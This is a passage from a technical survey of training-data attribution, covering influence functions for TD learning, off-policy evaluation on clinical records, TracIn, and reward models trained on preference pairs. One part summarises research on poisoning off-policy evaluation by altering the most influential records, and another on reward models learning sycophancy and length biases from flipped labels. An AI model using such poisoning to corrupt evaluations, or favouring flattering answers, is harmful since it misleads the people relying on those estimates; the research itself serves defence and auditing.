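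In the lookup-table example without a penalty, S has an influence of 1 on itself in this older sense, X has an influence of 0.9 on S, and Y has none. Dividing each state's influence by its number of recorded transitions gives the amount V(S) would rise if the reward on one of those transitions were one unit higher. For one of the ten links, that amount is 0.1, although deleting the link changes nothing. For either of X's transitions, it is 0.45, although deleting one lowers V(S) and deleting the other raises it.

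The response is the quantity to use when correcting a wrongly recorded reward, as it is when changing a target in regression. It gives the exact effect of the correction as long as the transitions and the policy stay fixed.

### When the best action changes

All the formulas above value a fixed policy. Many agents instead learn the value of acting as well as possible, using the target

r + γ maxₐ Q(s′, a)

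where the maximum is over the actions available in s′. The action with the highest estimated value is called the greedy action. As long as the greedy actions stay the same, the agent is in effect valuing a fixed policy, and the LSTD formulas apply with state-action pairs in place of states. Deleting a transition can make a different action greedy, and then the formulas describe a policy that the agent no longer follows.

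Suppose S offers two actions. One leads to X, as before. The other, also recorded ten times, always leads to a state Z. Z ends the episode, once with a reward of 0.8 and once with a reward of 0. Z is worth 0.4, so the agent prefers X, and the value of S is again 0.45.

| Deleted transition | New value of S, choice fixed | New value of S, choice updated | Influence, choice fixed | Influence, choice updated |
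|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, reward 1 | 0 | 0.36 | +0.45 | +0.09 |
| X, reward 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Z, reward 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Z, reward 0 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0 | −0.27 |

When X loses its reward, the agent switches to Z, so the value falls by only 0.09. The fixed-policy formula overstates this fall by a factor of five. When Z's zero-reward transition is removed, Z becomes the better choice and the value of S rises by 0.27. The formula gives that transition no influence because the old policy never goes to Z.

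In a lookup table, the error from holding the policy fixed always has the same sign. After a deletion the agent could keep its old policy, so choosing a new one cannot give a lower estimated value than keeping the old one. The true signed influence is therefore never greater than the fixed-policy figure. This argument does not hold in general for function approximation, because the fitted values may not be the values of any policy in the recorded data.

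First-order influence avoids the problem unless two actions are tied. A very small change in a transition's weight does not alter a strict preference, so the value changes at the same rate as it would under the fixed policy. At a tie, increasing and decreasing a transition's weight can change the value at different rates, in which case there is no single first-order influence.

When an agent collects its own data, removing a sample can also change which samples it collects afterwards, because the updates change its policy. *RL-IF* (2026) separates this effect from the removed sample's effect on the updates. The LSTD formulas include only the effect on the updates.

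Updating the policy is easier to handle if the best action varies smoothly with the data, as it does for the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard controller for systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. *Stochastic Trajectory Influence Functions for LQR* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates how the predicted cost changes when a trajectory is left out and the controller is redesigned from the remaining data. The derivation assumes that the solution to the controller's design equation is unique and twice differentiable near the fitted model, which rules out sudden switches like the one from X to Z.

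A trajectory affects the predicted cost by changing both the fitted dynamics and the estimated amount of random noise, which comes from the residuals of the same fit. Scores that included both effects agreed almost perfectly with exact refitting when the real system was linear, and less well when it was not. The tests covered a motor, a mass on a spring and two quadrotor drone tasks.

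## Estimating a policy's value from another policy's data

Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of one policy, the evaluation policy, from data collected under another, the behaviour policy. For example, hospital records show how patients fared under their doctors' decisions, and the designers of a different treatment policy want to know how those patients would have fared under it before trying it on anyone. One of the two main methods is bootstrapping, in which each target uses the action that the evaluation policy would take in the next state. The other, importance sampling, weights the recorded returns by sampling ratios.

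The sampling ratio for a whole trajectory is the product of the ratios for its individual actions. The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel. If the evaluation policy is four times as likely as the behaviour policy to take the first recorded action, and equally likely to take the second, the ratio for the two steps is 4. Long trajectories can have extreme ratios. A ratio of 1.5 at each of 20 steps gives a product of about 3,325, and a single action that the evaluation policy would never take makes the product zero.

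### The influence of a trajectory

Suppose there are N trajectories, and trajectory j has ratio wⱼ and return gⱼ. Plain importance sampling averages the products:

v̂ = (1/N) Σ wⱼgⱼ

Each trajectory contributes one number to an average, so the formula for the influence of a return on an average still applies, with wⱼgⱼ in place of the return:

(wⱼgⱼ − v̂)/(N − 1)

Self-normalised importance sampling, also called weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the ratios, W, instead of by N:

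v̂ = Σ wⱼgⱼ/W

Without trajectory j, the numerator is Wv̂ − wⱼgⱼ and the denominator is W − wⱼ. Subtracting the new estimate from the old one gives the influence:

wⱼ(gⱼ − v̂)/(W − wⱼ)

Gottesman and colleagues derive both formulas, with the opposite sign. The self-normalised formula is a special case of the leave-one-out formula from regression. Its estimate v̂ is the constant that minimises the squared error weighted by each trajectory's ratio, so gⱼ − v̂ is the residual and wⱼ/W is the leverage. A large sampling ratio therefore lets a trajectory move the estimate, but only if its residual is not zero.

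For three trajectories with ratios of 4, 1 and 1 and returns of 0.5, 1 and 0, the plain estimate is 1 and the self-normalised estimate is 0.5.

| Sampling ratio | Return | Influence, plain | Influence, self-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

The trajectory with the largest ratio has no influence on the self-normalised estimate, because its return equals the estimate from the other two trajectories. Under plain importance sampling, its ratio times its return is 2, while the average of these products is 1, so deleting it halves the estimate. Including it raises the plain estimate even though its return of 0.5 is below that estimate, so a ranking by prediction error would give its influence the wrong sign.

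The influence of a trajectory therefore depends on both the dataset and the estimator. Gottesman and colleagues also found this when they applied three estimators to one dataset of simulated cancer treatment. The third was per-decision importance sampling, which weights each reward only by the ratios of the actions up to that point. The distribution of influence and the five most influential trajectories differed between the estimators.

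The plain influences also depend on the zero point of the reward scale. Adding 10 to all three returns raises the plain influence of the first trajectory from 0.5 to 10.5 but leaves the self-normalised influences unchanged. A trajectory with a ratio of zero has no influence on the self-normalised estimate, but it still counts towards N in the plain estimate, where its influence is −v̂/(N − 1).

These formulas assume that the behaviour policy is known. Hospital records do not include the probability that a doctor would choose each treatment, so analysts usually estimate it from the same data, and deleting a trajectory then changes the ratios of the others. Suppose ten patients start in the same state. Five receive treatment A, with an average return of 0.6, and five receive treatment B. The evaluation policy always chooses A. If the probability of A is known to be 0.5, deleting one patient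 who received B raises the plain estimate from 0.6 to 0.667. If the analyst estimates the probability by counting, the deletion changes that probability from 5/10 to 5/9, the ratios for the A patients fall from 2 to 1.8, and the plain estimate stays at 0.6.

The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a common summary of the ratios and equals 2 for the three trajectories above. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends that studies report it along with uncertainty intervals, simple clinical baselines and the results of several estimators. A low effective sample size indicates that a few trajectories may dominate, but the calculation doesn't include their returns, so it cannot show which of them the estimate depends on.

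### A density ratio times a TD error

Statisticians use "influence function" in a related but different sense. If m is the average of n returns and μ is the true mean, then

m − μ = (1/n) Σ (Gᵢ − μ)

Each return Gᵢ contributes (Gᵢ − μ)/n to the error of the average m, and Gᵢ − μ is the influence function of the average. Replacing the unknown μ with m gives the first-order influence of a return, (Gᵢ − m)/n. In large samples, the error of many other estimators is also approximately an average of influence function values. Such an estimator's mean squared error is then approximately the variance of its influence function divided by n.

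Several estimators of the same quantity can have different influence functions. The one with the smallest variance is the efficient influence function, and its variance sets a lower limit on the large-sample error of any estimator that meets certain regularity conditions. Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*, derived it for the value of a policy, assuming that the environment's rules stay the same over time. For a transition from state s under action a, it is

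ω(s, a) × [r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)]

The density ratio ω(s, a) is the discounted frequency with which the evaluation policy visits s and takes a, divided by the frequency of that pair in the data. It is a sampling ratio for a single state-action pair rather than for a whole trajectory. The term in brackets is the TD error, calculated with the evaluation policy's true values.

This formula multiplies a density ratio between the two policies by a prediction error, and both quantities are often called "importance". Because they are multiplied, a surprising outcome has little effect on the estimate's accuracy if the evaluation policy seldom reaches the situation where it occurred, and even a large density ratio has no effect if the outcome is exactly what the true values predict.

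The lookup-table formula for TD learning has the same structure, since it multiplies the TD error by the expected visits to a state divided by the number of transitions recorded from it. In the earlier log of 14 transitions, a path from S was expected to make 0.9 discounted visits to X, and X accounted for 2/14 of the data, which gives a ratio of 6.3. Multiplying by the TD error of 0.5 and dividing by 14 gives 0.225, the first-order influence found before. Kallus and Uehara multiply the policy's value by 1 − γ, which rescales every influence by the same constant.

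The efficient influence function does not give the effect of a deletion. It uses the true values and frequencies, which nobody knows, and it lacks the leverage correction, so it can be zero for a lone link on which the estimate depends.

The ratio applied to a record can also be very different depending on what the analyst assumes about the environment. In a companion paper, *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2019), Kallus and Uehara compare two cases. If the next state may depend on the whole history, the TD error at each step is multiplied by the ratio for the entire trajectory so far, and the lower limit on error generally grows exponentially with the trajectory's length. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, the TD error is multiplied by the ratio for the state and action at that step, and the limit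 generally grows only polynomially.

Doubly robust estimators use this product. They start from a learned value for the initial state and add the TD errors along the trajectory, each multiplied by a ratio. The estimate converges to the correct value if either the value function or the ratios are correct. A correct value function makes the TD errors average to zero, and correct ratios make the added terms cancel any error in the value function. *DeepEN* (2025), a study of tube feeding in intensive care, evaluated its policies with an estimator of this type.

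Each trajectory again contributes one number to an average, so its influence is that number minus v̂, divided by N − 1. Gottesman and colleagues derive this formula for a value function learned independently of the trajectories. If the same trajectories train the value function, deleting one also changes the learned values, an effect the formula omits.

### Influence for fitted Q-evaluation

Gottesman and colleagues wanted doctors to help check off-policy estimates. They argue that the usual error bounds are often too wide to be useful, or rest on assumptions that medical records violate. A doctor cannot review thousands of transitions, but can judge a few if a program selects the ones the estimate depends on.

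Their main method is influence analysis for fitted Q-evaluation, which learns the evaluation policy's Q function by repeated regression. Each round fits a new Q to the targets r + γQ(s′, a′), which use the previous round's Q and the action a′ that the evaluation policy would take in s′. A transition's influence on the policy's value is its average influence on the values of the initial states. With linear functions, the solution has the same form as LSTD, so the effect of deleting a transition can be computed with a small correction to a matrix inverse.

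The kernel version estimates Q for a state and action by averaging the targets of all recorded transitions within a fixed distance. Deleting a transition can then change an estimate in two ways:

- If the transition is one of the N neighbours being averaged, the average changes. The influence through this route is the transition's target minus the estimate, divided by N − 1.
- If the transition is a neighbour of some other transition's next state and action, that other transition's target changes. The effect on the estimate is the same as if its reward had changed by γ times the change in the next value.

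After the initial evaluation, computing one transition's influence on one initial state takes roughly constant time. Analysing the whole dataset therefore takes less computation than the evaluation.

Gottesman and colleagues describe the result as exact, but it is exact only if no chain of recorded transitions leads back to the neighbourhood of the deleted one. The earlier example, a state with a loop back to itself and an exit with a reward of 1, does not meet this condition. With γ = 0.9, deleting the exit lowers the state's value from 0.909 to zero. The formula gives an influence of only 0.165, because it carries the change through the old network of neighbours, which still includes the exit. Refitting without each flagged transition would correct that transition's score, but would not find transitions that the formula had wrongly failed to flag.

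In a demonstration on a two-dimensional map, an agent took noisy diagonal steps from the origin, and the researchers removed most of the transitions from two regions. Only one of these sparse regions led to rewards. Over 200 simulated datasets, transitions in that region had much more influence than those in a dense region. Transitions in the other sparse region had very little influence because no rewards lay beyond them.

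### Four simulated evaluations

To check an evaluation, Gottesman and colleagues flag every transition whose influence is more than 5 percent of the value estimate in absolute size. If there are none, the evaluation passes this check. Otherwise, an expert judges whether each flagged transition is typical of what happens after that action in that state. If one is not, the analyst can reject the evaluation, remove or correct the record and repeat the analysis, or restrict the conclusion to initial states whose value estimates do not depend on that record.

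No expert is needed when an influential transition leads to a dead end, meaning a state where the data contain nothing similar to the evaluation policy's next action. Because the estimate depends on that transition, the data cannot support an evaluation of the policy, but the dead end shows what kind of data to collect.

The tests used a simulator of tumour growth with a monthly choice of whether to give chemotherapy. The evaluation policy treats the patient for 15 months and then stops until month 30. The behaviour policy usually does the same but sometimes acts at random. Because the true value is known in a simulator, the researchers could measure the error of each evaluation.

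| Conditions | Flagged transitions | Error in the value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of data | None | Under 1% |
| Deterministic tumour growth, less data | A sequence ending in a dead end | 38% |
| Some randomness in tumour growth | Several, close to the expected course | 8% |
| Extreme outliers | Several that begin normally and then depart from the expected course | 23% |

The researchers expect a clinician to accept the flagged transitions in the third case and reject those in the fourth, but no clinician reviewed the simulated patients. Each of the four cases is also a single example, so they show that the diagnosis can separate good evaluations from bad ones, but not how often it raises false alarms or misses a bad evaluation.

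A weakness of the 5 percent threshold is that it depends on the zero point of the rewards. In the example with three trajectories, the second has a self-normalised influence of 0.1, which is 20 percent of the estimate. If we added 10 to every return, its influence would still be 0.1, but that would be less than 1 percent of the estimate, and the trajectory would no longer be flagged for review. A threshold in units that matter to the decision, such as the difference in value between two treatment policies, would avoid this problem.

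### Six records from intensive care

The other main experiment used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. The patients had hypotension (dangerously low blood pressure), which doctors treat with intravenous fluids or vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Gottesman and colleagues used 346 stays to learn a policy and another 346, containing 6,863 transitions, to evaluate it. The policy chose the treatment given most often in the 50 most similar recorded states, as a tool that recommends common practice might.

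Each state had 29 variables, and each action combined one of four fluid doses with one of four vasopressor doses. The reward depended mainly on the next blood pressure reading, rising from −1 at 40 mmHg to 0 at 65 mmHg or above. An intensive-care specialist helped decide how much each variable should count when measuring the similarity of two patients.

The analysis flagged six transitions, fewer than one in a thousand. One had an influence equal to 29 percent of the value estimate. It began with a large drop in blood pressure, but the patient received no treatment. The specialist found stable blood pressure, normal urine output and an alert patient in the surrounding records. The low reading was probably a measurement error or a brief dip of no clinical importance. The researchers replaced it with the patient's last normal reading, 80 mmHg, and repeated the analysis, which no longer flagged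 the transition.

In another flagged transition, the patient's level of consciousness fell suddenly and blood pressure worsened, but treatment began only at the next time step. The specialist attributed the delay to an error in the recorded times. After the researchers moved two fluid treatments one step earlier, this transition also fell below the threshold. The paper shows the other four flagged transitions, two of them from the same patient, but doesn't report the specialist's verdict.

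These cases are good evidence that influence can help an expert find records worth questioning. They are weaker evidence that the corrections made the evaluation more accurate, since nobody knows the policy's true value. The drop in influence does not confirm the corrections either. Replacing an unusual blood pressure with a normal one is likely to give a record more neighbours, which would tend to reduce its influence even if the original reading was right.

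Errors that affect a whole dataset are harder to find this way. If every treatment were recorded one step late, no single late treatment would look unusual, and deleting one might change very little. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* reports a related problem in a simulated trial. Researchers often convert irregularly timed clinical decisions to a fixed schedule, and policies trained on such data can adapt poorly to real timing. Standard retrospective evaluation cannot detect this weakness if the evaluation data were converted to a similar schedule.

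### Would the largest TD errors have led to the same records?

Gottesman and colleagues did not rank the intensive-care records by TD error, so we can't tell from their results whether the specialist needed influence scores to find the two suspect records. A ranking by TD error would probably differ from one by influence, because a record with a small error and few neighbours can have more influence than one with a large error and many neighbours, as with the lone visit and the surprising return in regression.

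A list of TD errors would also include transitions with treatments that the evaluation policy would never choose. The kernel in the intensive-care study compares only identical actions, so these transitions cannot affect the policy's value, even if the model predicts their outcomes badly. An analyst could remove them before sorting, but the list would still contain large errors in states that the policy rarely reaches.

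The record with 29 percent influence might have appeared near the top of both lists. It showed a very low blood pressure, no treatment, and a normal pressure soon afterwards. If similar untreated patients usually stayed hypotensive, the model would have predicted a worse outcome and made a large error. But if there were few similar patients, the record's own outcome would have largely determined the prediction, and the error would have been small. The paper does not report how many neighbours the record had. Its code is public, so a researcher could compute both rankings and show an expert the top records from each without revealing which score selected them.

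Later work on deliberate data corruption comes closer to a comparison. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024) used influence to choose which recorded states to alter, and in which direction, to cause the largest error in a policy's estimated value. Their score measures how fast the estimate changes as a record's features change, so it captures sensitivity to editing a record rather than deleting it. It also includes the edit's effect on the estimated behaviour policy, and therefore on the sampling ratios.

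One of their comparison methods altered the data to increase the estimator's training loss instead of the error in the value estimate. It caused no significant error in the value, while the influence-based attack often caused large ones, so fitting the data badly evidently need not change the value estimate much. But this experiment compares ways of altering records and does not test whether sorting unaltered records by TD error would find the influential ones.

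To test how much the choice of records mattered, Lobo and colleagues also picked records at random, still using influence to decide how to alter them. This usually did less damage than altering the most influential records. The difference was small on the cancer simulator from Gottesman and colleagues' study and on a simulator of HIV treatment, possibly because the records there all had similar influence.

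Across five simulated problems, self-normalised importance sampling and a self-normalised per-decision version were usually the hardest to corrupt. Lobo and colleagues suggest that normalisation limits the effect of any one record. But on Mountain Car, where a car must climb out of a valley, the attack caused an error of 100 percent in the self-normalised estimate and less than 0.1 percent in two methods that learn a value function. On the HIV simulator, it caused an error of at most 0.1 percent in the self-normalised estimate and over 100 percent in both of the other methods.

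## Both scores in neural networks and reward models

A ridge or kernel model has one best fit, so deleting an example has one definite result. A deep network usually has many good fits, and the random starting parameters and the order of the data affect which one training approaches. Training often stops before reaching any of them. In deep networks, importance weights and influence depend on different approximations.

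### What each score requires

Computing a network's error on a training example takes one forward pass, and the errors alone are enough to rank examples. The representer formula also needs the penalised last layer described earlier, trained to a stationary point. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) had to fine-tune the last layer on the full training set to reach that point before comparing the formula's weights with other scores. The formula holds the earlier layers fixed, so it omits any effect an example had on the features.

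Influence functions require the inverse Hessian. A network with d parameters has a Hessian with d² entries, and inverting it takes time proportional to d³. One reward model described below has 42 million trainable parameters, which would mean about 1.8 quadrillion entries. Researchers therefore use substitutes:

- Iterative solvers find H⁻¹g from products of H with vectors, without storing H.
- Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, keep only the diagonal of the Hessian for a small network, and only the last layer's Hessian for a larger one.
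- K-FAC approximates each layer's block of the Hessian by a Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices.
- DataInf averages the inverses of simple one-example matrices instead of inverting their average.

Most of these methods also add damping, the small diagonal constant described earlier. Damping changes the result because it penalises movement away from the current parameters.

### Following the training run

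TracIn, the method that Garima and colleagues introduced, needs neither an inverse Hessian nor a stationary point. When gradient descent uses example j, the parameters move by −η∇ℓⱼ, and the loss on a query q falls by about η∇ℓⱼ·∇ℓ_q. TracIn adds up these falls over the training run. Replaying every step would be expensive, so the practical version sums over saved checkpoints:

TracIn(j, q) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇ℓⱼ(θₜ)·∇ℓ_q(θₜ)

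The same idea works for a value estimate, with the gradient of the estimate in place of the gradient of the query's loss. For squared error, ∇ℓⱼ is −rⱼψⱼ, where rⱼ is the example's current error and ψⱼ is the gradient of the model's output for that example. Example j therefore raises the estimate at x by about

Σₜ ηₜ rⱼ(t) ψⱼ(t)·ψₓ(t)

Each term is an error times a similarity, the same product as in a representer contribution, but with both factors measured during training.

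The earlier example of state P, with nine returns of 0 and one of 1, shows how this score differs from influence. If the estimate starts at 0 and each gradient descent step averages the gradients of all ten returns, with a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate settles at 0.1. But the individual errors never disappear, so the scores keep growing.

| Training steps | Score of the return of 1 | Score of each return of 0 | Sum of all ten |
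|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 9.01 | −0.99 | 0.10 |

Removing the return of 1 would lower the estimate by 0.1 in both cases. After 1,000 steps, the scores are almost the same as the representer contributions for λ = 0.1, which were 9.01 and −0.99. If all ten returns were 1, the errors would disappear and each return would score 0.1, although removing one would not change the estimate. Garima and colleagues regard this as an advantage over deletion.

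TracIn doesn't account for later training steps partly undoing earlier ones. Unrolled differentiation does, by multiplying each term by a factor of I − ηH for every later step. In the example, this factor is 0.9, and the score for the return of 1 converges to 0.09, which is its first-order influence.

Even the unrolled formula fails if it describes the wrong training algorithm. Most such formulas assume plain gradient descent, while most modern networks are trained with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each parameter's step separately. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived a formula for AdamW. They compared it and the plain gradient descent formula with the actual effect of leaving an example out of a single training step. The table gives rank correlations for some of their settings.

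| Model | Learning rate | Gradient-descent formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Small image network, MNIST | 10⁻⁵ | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The AdamW formula did better in every setting but still did poorly at high learning rates. It assumes that a small change in the parameters has a proportional effect on each later step, and the errors from this assumption grow with the size and number of steps.

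### The mismatch with retraining

The most direct test of an influence function is to delete one training example, retrain the network and compare the result with the prediction. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, did this for changes in test loss. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.999 for logistic regression, but only 0.032 for a multilayer perceptron, a small network of fully connected layers.

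They traced the mismatch to five sources:

- **Starting point.** Retraining usually begins from the original random parameters, whereas an influence function describes a small move away from the trained ones.
- **Damping.** The damping term holds the parameters near their current values, which ordinary retraining does not do.
- **Unfinished training.** If the network has not converged, further training changes it even when no example is missing.
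- **Linearisation.** The formula extrapolates from a very small change in weight to a full deletion.
- **Solver error.** The program only approximates H⁻¹g.

The starting point, the damping and the unfinished training accounted for most of the mismatch on every task. Linearisation and solver error were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people usually have in mind.

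They call the quantity that influence functions do approximate the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It starts from the trained parameters θₛ and, up to constant factors, minimises

Σᵢ D(f(xᵢ), fₛ(xᵢ)) − ℓⱼ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²

The first term penalises changes in the network's predictions on the training data. For squared error, D is half the squared difference between the new prediction f and the old prediction fₛ, so the old predictions take the place of the training targets. The second term rewards a *higher* loss on example j, which cancels that example's effect on the network. The third term is the damping.

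Suppose a state has ten returns of 1, but training stopped when its estimate had reached only 0.4. If someone removes one return and continues training to convergence, the estimate rises to 1. The rise comes entirely from the extra training, but it makes the removed return look as if it had been lowering the estimate. The PBRF without damping instead minimises ten copies of ½(v − 0.4)² minus one copy of ½(v − 1)², which gives v = 0.333. Removing a return of 1 therefore lowers the estimate, as it should. The fall of 0.067 equals the example's error of 0.6 divided by 9, which is the formula for deleting a value from an average. For a linear regression that has converged, the PBRF without damping is exactly the model refitted without the example.

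Bae and colleagues also compared influence functions with each kind of retraining for five networks trained on a tenth of MNIST. The table gives the correlations for the change in test loss.

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
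| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The retraining correlations are very imprecise because they are based on only 20 examples per network, deleted one at a time. The consistently high PBRF correlations are unlikely to be due to chance, although the rank correlation for LeNet was only 0.52.

A close match to the PBRF is enough for some purposes, such as finding examples that may be mislabelled, but an auditor can't use it to determine whether a value estimate would survive retraining from scratch.

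### Influence on a distribution of models

Retraining without a single example is also an unreliable way to measure that example's effect, because two runs on identical data can produce different networks. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore define influence as a change in the distribution of trained models. One version, mean influence, is the average estimate over many runs with the example minus the average over many runs without it.

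They describe leave-one-out retraining as noisy rather than broken. Suppose a value estimate has a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs, and deleting an example changes the estimate's mean by 0.001. Measuring that change with a standard error of 0.0005 would take about 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without it. With only one run of each, the difference would be almost entirely due to the randomness of training.

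An example can also affect the spread of the estimates across runs. In a small regression task, removing the example with the greatest effect on the whole distribution of predictions changed the mean only modestly but made the predictions vary much more. A different example had the greatest effect on the mean. On MNIST, Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions to find examples that affected the variance but barely affected the mean, and confirmed the effect by retraining. An ordinary influence score can miss such examples, which matter to anyone who needs a reproducible value estimate.

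They also prove that unrolled differentiation converges to the influence function under certain conditions, as it did for state P. The loss need not be convex, but the learning rate must shrink at a suitable rate and training must settle into a local minimum quickly enough. The two may still differ in directions where the loss is flat. On a dataset of concrete strength, their correlation reached about 0.9 late in training, and the flat directions made little difference to the predictions.

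### Which counterfactual a score estimates

The PBRF and mean influence define "without this example" differently. Li and colleagues classify the common methods by how each changes the example and how training responds. The last column of the table shows where the example's own error enters when the query is a value estimate.

| Method | Change to the example | Response of training | Error used |
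|---|---|---|---|
| Feature similarity | Raise the model's output there, whatever the label | One step | None |
| Gradient similarity | Add weight | One step | Final error |
| TracIn and unrolling | Add weight | The recorded training run | Error at each step or checkpoint |
| Influence function | Add a tiny weight | Re-optimise near the current fit | Final error |
| Leave-one-out | Remove it | Retrain | In linear regression, the error of a model that never saw the example |

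Li and colleagues show that the scores based on a loss gradient are, to first order, the product of three factors: a signal from the query, a similarity that depends on how training responds, and a signal from the training example. If the query is a value estimate, the first factor is 1, so the score is the familiar product of an importance weight and a similarity.

Influence on a query's loss is close to zero when the model already predicts the query well. Someone explaining a value estimate should therefore use the estimate itself, rather than its loss, as the query.

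### Reward models

A reward model learns its values from comparisons. Each training example is a prompt with two answers, one of which a labeller preferred. If the model gives the chosen answer the score r⁺ and the rejected one r⁻, the standard Bradley–Terry model predicts the labeller's choice with probability

p = σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

where σ is the logistic function. The loss is −log p, and the error is 1 − p, the probability that the model gives to the opposite preference. This error is the pair's importance weight, up to a constant. The pair's first-order influence on the score of some answer x is

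(1 − p) gᵀH⁻¹(ψ⁺ − ψ⁻)

where g, ψ⁺ and ψ⁻ are the gradients of the scores of x, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Adding the same constant to both scores in a pair leaves p unchanged, so comparisons determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt. A well-defined query is therefore the gap between two answers' scores, or a loss computed from such gaps.

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether influence could find biased preference labels. They trained Llama-3-8B reward models on 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's collection of human preferences for helpful answers. In one experiment they flipped 6.56 percent of the labels to favour the longer answer, and in another, 4.17 percent to favour the more sycophantic answer, the one that flattered or agreed with the user more.

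The researchers then ranked the training pairs by how much each raised the loss on a validation set chosen to expose the bias. The set for length contained 2,629 pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer, and the set for sycophancy contained 171 pairs in which people had preferred the less sycophantic one. To make the computation feasible, the researchers used DataInf and compressed each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000.

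The next table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen flipped pair ranks above a randomly chosen unflipped one. A random ranking would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Score | Length bias | Sycophancy bias |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on the validation loss | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Low confidence in the recorded label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Uncertainty between the two answers (entropy) | 0.589 | 0.533 |
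| Distance to the nearest validation pairs | 0.582 | 0.533 |
| Mahalanobis distance from the validation pairs | 0.576 | 0.560 |

The confidence score ranks pairs by 1 − p, so this comparison directly tests influence against an importance weight. Influence clearly did better, probably because the flipped labels followed a pattern. A reward model can learn to favour long answers, and then a label that favours a long answer no longer produces a large error.

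Influence scores also used more information, because the validation set contained examples of unbiased preferences. When Min and colleagues took the validation set from a different collection, HelpSteer2, the AUC fell to 0.620, about the same as the confidence score's AUC for length bias. But as few as 50 well-chosen validation pairs were enough for accurate detection.

They also applied the method to the original data, without artificial flips. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 highest-ranked pairs to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. Of the other highest-ranked pairs, the reviewers considered 38 correctly labelled and 15 ties, so flipping all 100 labels would introduce many new errors.

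Flipping the highest-ranked 9.84 percent of labels and retraining raised accuracy from 49.9 to 64.1 percent on pairs where people preferred the shorter answer, but lowered it from 44.9 to 38.1 percent on pairs where they preferred the longer one. On both groups combined, every model, including one trained on the original labels, had an accuracy between 47 and 50 percent, which is no better than guessing. The experiment therefore shows that the flips changed the direction of the length bias, but not that they produced a good reward model.

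As with other changes of target, ranking pairs by influence can give a different order from ranking them by the effect of flipping their labels. To first order, flipping a label has 1/(1 − p) times the effect of deleting the pair, where p is the probability the model gives the recorded label. This ratio is 10 at p = 0.9 and 1.25 at p = 0.2.

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweighted the training pairs instead of searching for wrong labels. They sampled many parameter settings near those of a trained reward model, Gemma 2 9B. For each of 74,508 training pairs, they measured the covariance across these samples between the pair's loss and the loss on a benchmark. If the samples follow a narrow Gaussian distribution with covariance proportional to H⁻¹, the covariance between the losses gives the usual influence formula, up to sign and a constant factor.

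The RM-Bench benchmark has an "Easy" part, where the better answer is longer or more elaborately formatted, and a "Hard" part, where the worse answer is. Wang and colleagues calculated the smallest reweighting of the training pairs that should, to first order, raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss. They then retrained the model with these weights.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
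|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| RM-Bench, Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| RM-Bench, overall | 66.9% | 66.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% |

The model relied less on style, but it was no more accurate overall. A simpler reweighting based only on length did far worse. The largest side effect was on safety prompts that a model should answer, where Easy accuracy fell from 96.3 to 52.2 percent. The researchers traced most of the drop to a small class of training pairs and confirmed this with an ablation. The ablation is stronger evidence than a ranking alone, though the researchers had used both benchmarks to choose the settings.

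Single preference labels usually matter little. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that halving the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers required randomly swapping about 16 percent of the labels for one small reward model and 33 percent for another. A researcher looking for the cause of a bias will therefore usually need to examine groups of labels.

### Finding wrong labels

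Wrong labels that don't follow a pattern should be easier to find from errors alone. Garima and colleagues changed 10 percent of the CIFAR-10 training labels, each time to the wrong class that a network trained on the correct labels found most likely. They then trained a new network and ranked the images by self-influence, TracIn's score for an image's effect on its own loss. For squared error, this would be

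Σₜ ηₜ rⱼ(t)² ‖ψⱼ(t)‖²

No separate query appears in this formula. It is an error score summed over training, with extra weight for examples that have large gradients.

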